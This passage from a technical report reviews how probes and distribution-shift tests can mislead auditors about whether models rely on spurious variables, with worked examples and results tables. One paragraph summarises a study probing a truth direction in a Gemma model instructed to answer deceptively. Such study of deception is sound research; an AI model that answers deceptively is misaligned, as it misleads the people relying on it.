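These false alarms can occur even when the activations don't encode the variable at all. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can also go wrong when the activations encode the variable perfectly, because it may still give weight to correlated features that add nothing to its accuracy.

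The theorem applies to probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression trained for long enough on perfectly separable data ends up with the same boundary. Suppose that some activations respond only to the environment variable and classify it perfectly, while others respond only to the main task. If the main-task activations also separate the examples nearest the boundary, the probe will use them. The proof starts from a probe that uses only the environment activations and adds a little weight on the main-task activations. This moves the nearest examples further from the boundary, and a small enough change does not bring the remaining examples too close.

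For example, suppose activation $b$ responds to the landscape in a picture and activation $a$ responds to the bird, with positive values for water and waterbirds and negative values for land and landbirds. In training pictures with a faint landscape, $b$ is 1 or −1 and the bird matches it, so $a = b$. In training pictures with a clear landscape, $b$ is 3 or −3 and the bird does not match, so $a$ is −1 or 1, respectively. A probe that reads only $b$ classifies every landscape correctly with a margin of 1. The sum $a + b$ also classifies every landscape correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin selects the sum. If a new picture shows a landbird in front of faint water, then $b = 1$ and $a = -1$. The sum is zero, so the probe cannot classify the landscape, even though $b$ alone still identifies it correctly.

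The audit set contained no such picture, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Adding both kinds of bird to the faint landscapes would have prevented the problem. Kumar and colleagues show that when a single activation carries the environment variable, as it does here, the probe uses other features only if those features separate the examples nearest the boundary.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

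*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) makes a similar point by comparing two scores, $T$ and $T + 0.5N$, where the target $T$ and the nuisance $N$ are each 0 or 1. On either score, every example with $T = 1$ gets at least 1 and every example with $T = 0$ gets at most 0.5, so both scores rank the examples perfectly. But only the second changes when $N$ changes and $T$ doesn't. In an audit for backgrounds, $T$ would be the background and $N$ the kind of bird.

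Klein measured this nuisance sensitivity in probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of target and nuisance, Klein fitted 70 kinds of linear probe on texts in which the two agreed 90% of the time, then scored the probes on pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance, such as a biography and a copy with the gender swapped. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best.

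| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Swapping neutral words for synonyms changed the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. Across the settings, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so choosing the most accurate probe does not guard against nuisance sensitivity.

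The product reviews show that the probes' sensitivity comes from correlations in their training texts. In natural reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in praise and complaints, while words such as "not" are twice as common in complaints. Yet when Klein selected training texts in which first-person wording went with negative reviews, the probes became at least as sensitive to it as to words such as "not". When target and nuisance were independent in the training texts, the average shift mostly disappeared for biographies and product reviews.

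For the restaurant reviews, a shift of up to 0.28 remained in Qwen. Its activations represent opinions about service and food along similar directions, so a probe for one partly detects the other. Klein reproduced this effect in synthetic activations with 256 dimensions. With balanced training data, increasing the overlap between the two directions raised nuisance sensitivity by more than 0.8 but changed the accuracy of standard probes by at most 0.03. Balancing the audit set therefore does not remove every false alarm of this kind.

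An auditor can detect any remaining nuisance sensitivity by editing only the nuisance, or by scoring the probe on examples in which target and nuisance disagree. Choosing probes by their performance on such examples lowered nuisance sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 in the settings where the usual choice was sensitive, and reduced average accuracy by at most 0.012. But the edits are imperfect. Two language models reread a sample of the accepted edits to words such as "not" and marked 12% to 22% as wrong, mostly because they changed the opinion or its strength.

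### Variables that a model encodes but does not use

A probe may read the right variable from the right features without showing whether the model relies on that variable. In the simulation by Rane and colleagues, 13 variables affected the images but not the target. These variables accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, but only 1% or 2% in the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this gap in language processing several years earlier, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. A probe still read tense from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data instead, the probe's accuracy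 was 82.9%.

Much of the information came from the initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. In a network of the same kind, starting with random word vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. An auditor can copy both controls by training a second model on data in which the environment variable never varies, and by repeating the probe without the pretrained parts. If the score stays the same, that result does not show that the task made the model encode the variable.

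In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and observing what the model could no longer do. They fitted a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common category. They then had the language model BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

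| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common category | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. The random control matters most for fine-grained parts of speech, where the method deleted 585 directions, because deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy by 38 points. The result for phrases also depends on the task. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points,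 compared with 0.4 for random directions.

A drop in accuracy after removing a property does not prove that the model used it, because the probe that locates the property may also pick up other features. In the bird example, the probe's direction is $a + b$, and deleting it sets both activations to zero in every faint picture. A bird classifier that reads only $a$ would then fail on those pictures, even though it never used the landscape. Kumar and colleagues proved that removal can corrupt features in this way and observed it on real text. Elazar and colleagues tried to detect such damage by giving the model the property's true value and retraining its last layer. This restored accuracy for most properties but not for grammatical relations, where accuracy reached only 73.8%.

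Even if a probe's direction affects the output, the features that contribute most to the probe may not be the ones causing the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to express the model's activations as sums of 16,384 features, with only a few active at once. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

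Removing the whole probe direction flipped the model's true-or-false answer for 18% of statements, so the probe had found something that the model used. But alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features mattered. Removing the 16 most aligned features flipped only 6% of answers, while removing 16 that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity flipped about 12%, even though the first removal moved the probe's own score about three times as much. Choosing features by sensitivity alone did no better than alignment, at 5%, and removing 16 random features flipped about 1%. These results come from one layer of one model.

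Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic-regression probe and found that its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty. The probe's training accuracy stayed at 98% or above at every penalty they tried, but the top 30 features under a strong penalty barely overlapped with the top 30 under no penalty. To identify the features responsible for the output, a researcher has to remove them and observe how the output changes.

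### When a readable action has almost no effect

A probe can also give false reassurance about a system variable. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in a small four-room grid, given the agent's action. They added up to 60 distracting cells that moved the same way whatever the agent did. They measured action separation, the average distance between a model's predictions for different actions from the same position. With 30 distractors, action separation fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, while validation loss kept improving.

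Li and colleagues took an ordinary predictor and subtracted its average prediction over all actions, leaving only the differences between actions. A linear probe recovered the agent's own effect from those differences with an $R^2$ of 0.70. The probe could use large weights to magnify tiny differences, but a planner that compares the predictions gets the differences at their actual size. The planner reached its goal in 57% of attempts with the ordinary predictor and 92% with a model that handled the action's effect in a separate component.

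Action separation had collapsed in that better model too, so the separation could not have predicted which model would control the agent well. In this grid, some healthy models had a separation of 0.002 and some failed ones had 0.008. An auditor should therefore vary the action and also test the planner. Validation loss can't replace these tests, because in 17 of 36 runs on the video game Freeway, the saved model with the lowest loss nearly ignored the action.

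The advantage in control did not carry over to a simulated robot arm. There, planning with the better model reached loosely defined goals 10% of the time, compared with 57% for random actions. Li and colleagues suspect the models were too inaccurate over several steps.

### Variables that a probe misses

A linear probe can miss a variable that the activations encode nonlinearly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 combinations of language model and task. In ten of them, adding a vector to the activations made the model perform the task, but two linear methods could not read the answer from any layer. A small neural network could read it in five of the ten. In one case, the linear methods had the right answer among their top ten guesses 8% of the time, compared with 91% for the network. The network reached only 35% on a control task with random labels, so memorising does not explain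 its success. The same control showed that six other apparent successes were false.

Fitting a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one would catch such cases, but they seem to be uncommon. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared the two on real language-model activations in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The nonlinear probe, a neural network, was noticeably better in four settings and slightly worse in the typical one. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which had far more data, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at most about one percentage point. With a small audit set, a nonlinear probe may fail only because it has too few examples.

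Linear probes can also miss nonlinear traces of a variable that remain after its removal. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) deleted everything in a model's activations that a linear function of a molecule's composition could predict. A linear probe for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, then scored about zero, but decision trees still scored between 0.68 and 0.95. Later, nonlinear layers may therefore still be able to use a variable after linear probes fail to find it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes limiting what a probe can compute itself by using only families of nonlinear probes that remain equivalent when the activations are rescaled, mixed or shifted.

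A probe can score poorly on a variable that the model relies on if that variable shares a direction with another. Suppose that the only activation carrying the outside force $e$ is $h = e + 3x$, where $x$ is an unrelated variable with the same variance. No probe on this activation can separate the two, and a linear probe for the force scores 0.10. But if the output equals $h$, it changes by one unit for every unit of force. Comparing inputs that differ only in the force would show this dependence.

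A variable may also occupy directions in which the activations vary little. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network learned to output both an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four inputs was odd). It was perfectly accurate on both, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a similar network in which the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Methods based on the directions of greatest variance mostly found the easy feature. ICON, like reverse predictivity, can therefore give a low share to a variable that the output depends on.

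Ridge probes can also miss a variable that the activations encode at a small scale. If an activation equals $0.01e$ and $e$ has variance 1, an unpenalised probe recovers $e$ perfectly by multiplying by 100. With 1,000 examples and a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the weight shrinks to 9.1 and the $R^2$ falls to 0.17. Scaling each activation to unit variance solves the problem when a single unit encodes the variable. When the variable is encoded in a low-variance combination of units that each vary a lot, the auditor has to choose the penalty by cross-validation.

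No probe can find a variable that nobody labelled. A large unexplained share in ICON can be a sign of a missing variable, but it can also come from nonlinear coding. The share was about 22% for the output of the brain-age model and roughly 80% or more in the hidden layers of the skin classifiers, so a large value is too common to be alarming on its own. Omitting a variable can also make a model seem to rely on a listed variable that is only correlated with the missing one. Rane and colleagues found that a model trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans relied mainly on sex. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on data balanced by sex and 50% for chance. If they had left sex off the list, they could have mistaken this for reliance on a correlated variable such as body mass index. Test data from a new hospital or recording site can reveal a problem even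 if nobody has named its cause, provided that the unlisted variable differs there.

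## When do performance tests give the wrong answer?

A performance test can pass a model that relies on a spurious variable if that variable is still linked to the target in the shifted data. It can also fail a model that does not rely on the variable, because shifted data usually differ from the training data in several ways. Some environment variables help a model under a shift, so a tester who removes them all may make the model worse.

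### Outside datasets that contain the same shortcut

For a shifted test set, many testers use a dataset that someone else collected for the same task. Štefánik and colleagues checked whether such datasets detect reliance that can also be measured directly. They ranked ten question-answering models, all trained on SQuAD, by accuracy on each of five outside datasets, and then by average reliance on five known shortcuts, measured as the relative drop in accuracy described earlier.

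They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In a further experiment, shown in the last column of the table, they trained one model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured how much it relied on the shortcuts.

| Dataset | $\tau$ with the ranking by reliance | Average reliance after training on it |
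|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD, ordinary test data | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ten models form 45 pairs. Ranking the models by accuracy on TriviaQA put about 41 of those pairs in the same order as ranking them by reliance. Accuracy on ordinary test data matched about 38 pairs, and accuracy on NaturalQuestions matched about 25, barely more than half. TriviaQA's lead over ordinary data is only two or three pairs and may be luck. Ordinary data led the two worst datasets by much more, so a tester who chose either of those would have done better using ordinary test data.

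A version of T5 had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average reliance was 4.65%, against 3.61% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA. The difference is about one percentage point. Štefánik and colleagues report that choosing the most accurate model in this way increases reliance by 23%, although these two averages give 29%. The ELECTRA model happened to have the highest accuracy on SearchQA, even though SearchQA accuracy had a low correlation with reliance, so a test that ranks models poorly overall can still lead to a good choice.

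The last column partly explains these failures. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD, so the same shortcuts must also work in those datasets, where using them doesn't lower accuracy. But shared shortcuts cannot fully explain the failures, because models trained on TriviaQA rely on them heavily and accuracy on TriviaQA still gave the best ranking of the models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format also matters. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so accuracy on these datasets may partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

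### When ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together

On many benchmarks, the models with the highest accuracy on ordinary data also have the highest accuracy on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, because the models fall near a rising line on a plot of the two accuracies. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they audited. They argue that benchmarks with this pattern do not contain the kind of shift that makes a spurious correlation harmful, and they disagree with those who take the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

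Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If a second hospital also supplied X-rays taken after treatment, the model would pass a test there but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

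How far must a link change before reliance on it costs more than it brings? An equation from Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes this easy to calculate. In a version with one unstable feature, the target is

$$y = a x + s\, b\, r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ has a stable link to $y$, $r$ has an unstable one, and $s$ is 1 in training. Let $x$ and $r$ be independent, and let $r$ and the noise have variance 1. A predictor that learned from both features has a squared error of $1 + (1-s)^2 b^2$ on the test data. A predictor that learned from $x$ alone has an error of $1 + s^2 b^2$. Machlanski and colleagues compared $s = 1$ with $s = -1$. The table fills in the values between, for $b = 1$.

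| Strength of the unstable link, $s$ | Error using $x$ and $r$ | Error using $x$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The predictor that ignores $r$ becomes the better one only when the link loses more than half its strength. If the link weakens by less than that, the model that relies on $r$ does better on both the ordinary and the shifted data, so a comparison between models favors the reliance it was meant to expose. The exact threshold is specific to this equation, but the earlier example with two cues also had a break-even point. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives the general condition, which is that the link must be reversed or sufficiently weakened. It also shows that benchmarks with a reversed link do not have a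 strong positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

If ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together across many models, the benchmark is a poor place to look for harm from spurious variables. It may still predict performance well on data that resembles it. It is less safe to draw the opposite conclusion when shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises, because the fall can have other causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to stop the two accuracies from rising together.

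Shifts that meet the condition are hard to find in collected data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that changed the correlations between variables.

### Failing groups inside a passing average

A test set may contain a sufficiently strong shift for some examples and not for others. In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues searched seven standard test sets for groups of examples on which better models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, needs no labels for backgrounds or other environment variables:

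1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same ordinary data. They used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
2. Record each model's accuracy on ordinary test data, and whether it gets each shifted example right.
3. Fix the number $S$ of examples to select, and give each example $j$ a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to minimise
$$\text{corr}\big(A_{\text{ordinary}},\, A_{\text{selected}}(w)\big) + \lambda \Big(S - \sum_j w_j\Big)^2,$$
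where the correlation runs over models and the second term keeps the selection at the chosen size.
4. Compute the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

For photographs from wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole shifted set but −0.77 over 1,000 selected pictures, about a sixth of the set. Many of the selected pictures showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training data, with animals centred in daylight. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 over 55,000 selected pictures, 77% of the total. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. In a dataset of drawings, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the total.

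A search this flexible might find such groups in any data, so its results need controls. Randomly selected examples still showed the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero for the examples that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect had not just selected hard images. The X-ray result also held when the models used for selection and checking came from different architecture families, though its strength changed.

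Wrong labels are harder to rule out. In a task with two classes, a model that correctly diagnoses a mislabelled X-ray is marked wrong, so better models score worse on mislabelled images. The correlation would still be negative if the selection also included images on which all models score alike, because it measures how consistently accuracy falls as models improve, not how far. But when Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models without training them on these datasets, the correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have hurt the better models there too, so this result counts against wrong labels as the whole explanation.

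Even a well-founded negative correlation does not identify the spurious variable. Salaudeen and colleagues could look for it in the X-ray data by comparing the selected patients' records with everyone else's. Most datasets have no such records, and when the researchers tried having language models describe the selected pictures, the results were inconsistent.

### Extra error without reliance

The opposite mistake is to blame an environment variable for errors it did not cause. The moving noise floor in Liu's test is one example. Three others can arise even if the best possible predictor would do equally well on both sets.

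The shifted set may contain more of the inputs on which the model was already less accurate. Suppose a bird classifier is right on 95% of sharp pictures and 70% of blurred ones. If a tenth of the ordinary pictures are blurred, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If half of the shifted pictures are blurred, its overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of picture hasn't changed.

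A change in the balance of labels has a similar effect. A classifier that detects 80% of diseased patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones has an accuracy of 93.5% where a tenth of patients have the disease and 87.5% where half do. Reporting the detection and clearance rates separately removes this problem, because both are the same in the two groups.

A performance test can also mislead when a shift in the environment variable produces inputs unlike those in training. The pull on Liu's oscillator is $0.5s + s^3$. The cubic term is tiny near rest, so a model trained only on small movements could learn a pull of $0.5s$ and be off by just 2% at $s = 0.1$. At $s = 1$, the true pull is 1.5 and the model's is 0.5. If a stronger outside force (the environment variable) pushes the oscillator that far, the error will grow sharply because the model lacks the cubic term, even if the model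 doesn't rely on the force.

### Separating a shortcut from a change of conditions

Detectors of fake speech show both kinds of failure. They do well on standard benchmarks and often much worse on new recordings. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, set out to separate two explanations. They distinguish three influences on a recording:

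- traces that speech synthesis itself leaves in the sound, which a detector should use
- by-products of how someone prepared the fakes, such as unusually short or long silences
- effects of the channel, such as telephone compression, which alter real and fake speech alike

Rubio and colleagues call a change in the channel "domain shift". It can reduce a detector's performance even if the detector has learned the right features. For a shortcut, they require that the by-product be associated with the label in the training data and that the detector's activations still depend on the by-product once the synthesis traces are known.

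The first condition can be checked by counting. In the 2019 training collection, silence separated real from fake speech well. To test the second condition, Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings, which should leave the synthesis traces intact. They kept the decision threshold fixed and measured the relative increase in detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. They compared detectors trained using a standard method of distorting the sound to detectors whose more varied training included trimmed silences.

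The table shows the effect of adding noise to the start of the fake recordings only. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Detector | Test collection | Original cost | Relative increase | Cost with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2019 | 0.004 | 65.95 | 0.27 |
| Standard | 2021 | 0.302 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed | 2021 | 0.442 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

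The standard detector clearly relied on something that the padding changed. Adding noise or silence at the end also raised its cost on the 2019 collection about 44-fold. But the relative increase exaggerates the difference between the detectors, because the standard one started with almost no errors. In absolute terms, its cost rose by 0.26 and the trimmed detector's by 0.09. With the padding added, the standard detector still had a slightly lower cost than the trimmed one.

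The relative increase in cost fell from 65.95 in the 2019 data to 0.67 in the 2021 data, mostly because the starting cost was higher in 2021. The absolute increase was 0.20 in 2021, not far below the 0.26 of 2019. Rubio and colleagues, however, take the fall in the ratio as a sign that the link between silence and label had largely disappeared from the 2021 data.

Rubio and colleagues also conclude that the trimmed detectors no longer depend on the shortcut at all. But when they added noise to the start of both real and fake recordings, the cost metric for another trimmed detector, trained on more data, rose from 0.26 to about 0.91, which fits that conclusion poorly. The varied training probably reduced reliance on silence, but it did not make every detector insensitive to padding, and it included changes other than trimming.

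For contrast, they tested telephone compression. GSM, a common format, raised the cost of the standard detector by 81% and of the trimmed one by 68%. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from both real and fake speech hurt every detector, which they attribute to the loss of genuine speech cues. They interpret similar damage across detectors as domain shift, and damage to only some detectors as a shortcut. This is a useful clue but not proof, since disrupting a shortcut that every detector had learned would also hurt them all.

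### Splitting a drop into its causes

Controlled interventions are not always possible. When a tester has only two sets of labelled data, statistics can still divide the extra error into parts. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky proposed such a split in 2023. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on inputs like $x$ in the ordinary data, and $R_Q(x)$ its average error on the same inputs in the shifted data. Let $S$ be a mix of inputs that occur in both sets. The total increase is then

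$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed link to the target}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}} .$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three parts always add up to the whole. To calculate them, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Pool equal numbers of ordinary and shifted inputs, and train a classifier to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that an input comes from the shifted set.
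2. Weight each ordinary example by $\pi(x)$ and each shifted example by $1 - \pi(x)$. Both weighted sets then have the same mix of inputs, $S$, in which inputs common to both sets count most.
3. Average the model's errors over each set, with and without the weights, and subtract.

Suppose that a hospital's X-rays are 80% clear and 20% blurred, and a model's error rates on them are 5% and 20% respectively. At a second hospital, 40% are clear, 40% are blurred and 20% show children, whom the first hospital never treated. The model's error rates there are 10%, 25% and 40% respectively. Its overall error is 8% at the first hospital and 22% at the second. The shared mix of X-rays is two thirds clear and one third blurred, and on that mix the model's error is 10% at the first hospital and 15% at the second. Of the 14 extra points, 2 come from more blurred X-rays, 5 from a changed link between X-ray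 and diagnosis, and 7 from the children.

Spurious reliance may not show up in the middle part of the split, which measures change in the link from input to target. For example, a bird classifier might err on 2% of pictures in which bird and background match and on 40% of those in which they do not. Its error is then 3.9% when 95% of pictures match and 21% when half do. The input is the whole picture, bird and background together, and its correct label is the same in both sets, so the link from input to target has not changed. The split therefore attributes all 17.1 extra points to the change in the mix of inputs, although reliance on the background caused them.

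The result depends on what the tester includes in $x$. If $x$ describes only the bird, the change in background alters the average error for a given bird, so the extra error is counted in the middle part. A tester who wants to detect reliance should therefore define $x$ by the system variables. Even then, the middle part includes the effect of any other change in how inputs relate to labels, such as when a second hospital uses a different standard for diagnosis.

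*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) examines failures in different parts of the model separately. Holding the activations fixed isolates failures of the classifier on top. Correcting these failures significantly improved performance on new data, even with the most basic training methods. The experiments also confirmed that a model can do well in new environments even if its activations differ across environments, and that making the activations similar does not guarantee good performance.

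### Environment variables that help under a shift

So far, this report has treated reliance on an environment variable as a fault if the variable's link to the target can change. A common remedy is to train only on the causes of the target, on the theory that causal mechanisms stay the same when the environment changes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, by Nastl and Hardt, tested this remedy on 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

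For each task, they sorted the features by what existing research says about cause and effect. For example, in predicting whether a person has diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They counted obesity as only arguably a cause, because treatment can also affect weight. For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, chose the one that was most accurate on validation data from the training domains, and tested it on people from a different group or place.

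In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only causes of the target, in both the original domain and the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more between domains than that of the causes-only models. Adding the target's effects to its causes as features improved accuracy in the new domain. A model trained only on causes cannot rely on features it never received, yet it scored lower on the performance test, just as an oscillator model that leaves out the force gets the worse ratio.

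Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory, which guarantees that a predictor built on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if features can change by any amount while the mechanism stays fixed. When features change only mildly, another predictor may do much better. The guarantee also requires data on every direct cause, and these tasks may well lack it. For two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features met the strict standard for a cause.

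*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that environment variables can be useful when causes of the target are missing from the data. It considers a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable $U$ that influences both a feature $X$ and the target $Y$ and differs between environments. Suppose that $Y = X - 3U$ and that $X$ averages $U$ in each environment. In environments where $U$ is 0, 1 and 2, $Y$ averages 0, −2 and −4. A model that receives only $X$ will learn from the pooled data that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises, although $Y$ rises with $X$ within every environment.

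In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that a regression on $X$ alone learned the wrong direction, as did several methods designed to find stable relationships. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a variable that carried information about $U$ further improved predictions in new environments. Such a variable can help even if it doesn't cause $Y$, because the model can use it to infer which environment it is in. Reddy and colleagues also report evidence that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks.

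Machlanski and colleagues, arguing for the causal side, reply that the 16 tasks did not test the theory's central claim. They re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in a task about income, had links to the target that changed strongly between domains, while the links for many other features hardly changed. Either the labels of cause and effect were wrong or hidden variables interfered. In those conditions, the model with every feature should perform better. But when the unstable link was reversed, as in the last row of the table for their equation, the model restricted to the stable feature performed better.

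The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Machlanski and colleagues accept that a non-causal link can be stable across the environments that matter, as when a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. Nastl and Hardt accept that a strong enough shift favours causal features, and their own simulations show it. The two sides disagree about the practical implications. Nastl and Hardt say advocates of causal methods must produce real datasets on which those methods succeed, so a simulated example is not enough.

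Based on the reply, testers can check how much each feature's link to the target changes between domains, but measuring that change requires labelled data from the new domain. Until they have that data, they have to rely on knowledge of the subject.

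## What goes wrong when encoders are sorted into two classes?

Probes and performance tests return numbers on a scale, but people who have to act on the results often want a label. Liu's label for the oscillator models, "environment-dominant", depends on the ratio of a model's largest single-unit correlation with the outside force, $e$, to its largest with the position, $s$:

$$q = \frac{\max_j |r(h_j, e)|}{\max_j |r(h_j, s)|},$$

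where $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and each model has 32 units. Liu set the threshold at 1.00 but reports in the supplement that the ratios are concentrated between 0.99 and 1.05. This holds both for the unconstrained models, which learned to forecast both variables, and for the grounded models, which learned to forecast only the position. Raising the threshold to 1.05 removes almost every label.

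| Threshold for $q$ | Unconstrained | Grounded | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 28 of 51 (55%) | 12 of 49 (24%) | $p = 0.0023$ |
| 1.05 | 1 of 51 (2%) | 0 of 49 (0%) | $p = 1$ |

Liu gives the first $p$-value, and the second can be calculated from the counts. Liu concludes that the probe found a small asymmetry between the groups, not two distinct kinds of model. That is fair, but the second row is not evidence that the groups are alike, because with only one labelled model among 100, Fisher's test cannot give a $p$-value below 0.49, whichever group that model belongs to.

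Lowering the threshold would matter just as much. Liu's description implies that more than half of the grounded models lie between 0.99 and 1.05. If so, a threshold of 0.99 would label most grounded models environment-dominant, and raising it by 0.06 would label none of them that way.

### Why a small difference looks large

Suppose $q$ is normally distributed in two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each and means of 1.001 in group A and 0.993 in group B. These invented values roughly reproduce Liu's percentages at a threshold of 1.00.

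| Threshold | Group A above it | Group B above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 62% |
| 1.00 | 54% | 24% |
| 1.01 | 18% | 4% |
| 1.02 | 3% | 0.3% |

The averages differ by less than 1%, yet the percentages at 1.00 differ by 30 points. For a small shift $\delta$ between two distributions of the same shape, the gap between the proportions above a threshold $c$ is approximately

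$$p_A - p_B \approx f(c)\,\delta,$$

where $f(c)$ is the density of values at the threshold. The gap is large if the threshold falls where the values crowd together and small if it falls in a tail.

Medical statisticians know this problem from responder analyses, which count the patients whose improvement passes a threshold. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) considers two groups whose averages differ by half a standard deviation. With the threshold midway between the averages, 60% of one group and 40% of the other count as responders. With the threshold two standard deviations higher, the figures are 4.0% and 1.2%. *Clinical trials and the response rate illusion* (2007) explains that a difference in response rates counts how many more people were moved past the threshold, not how many more improved.

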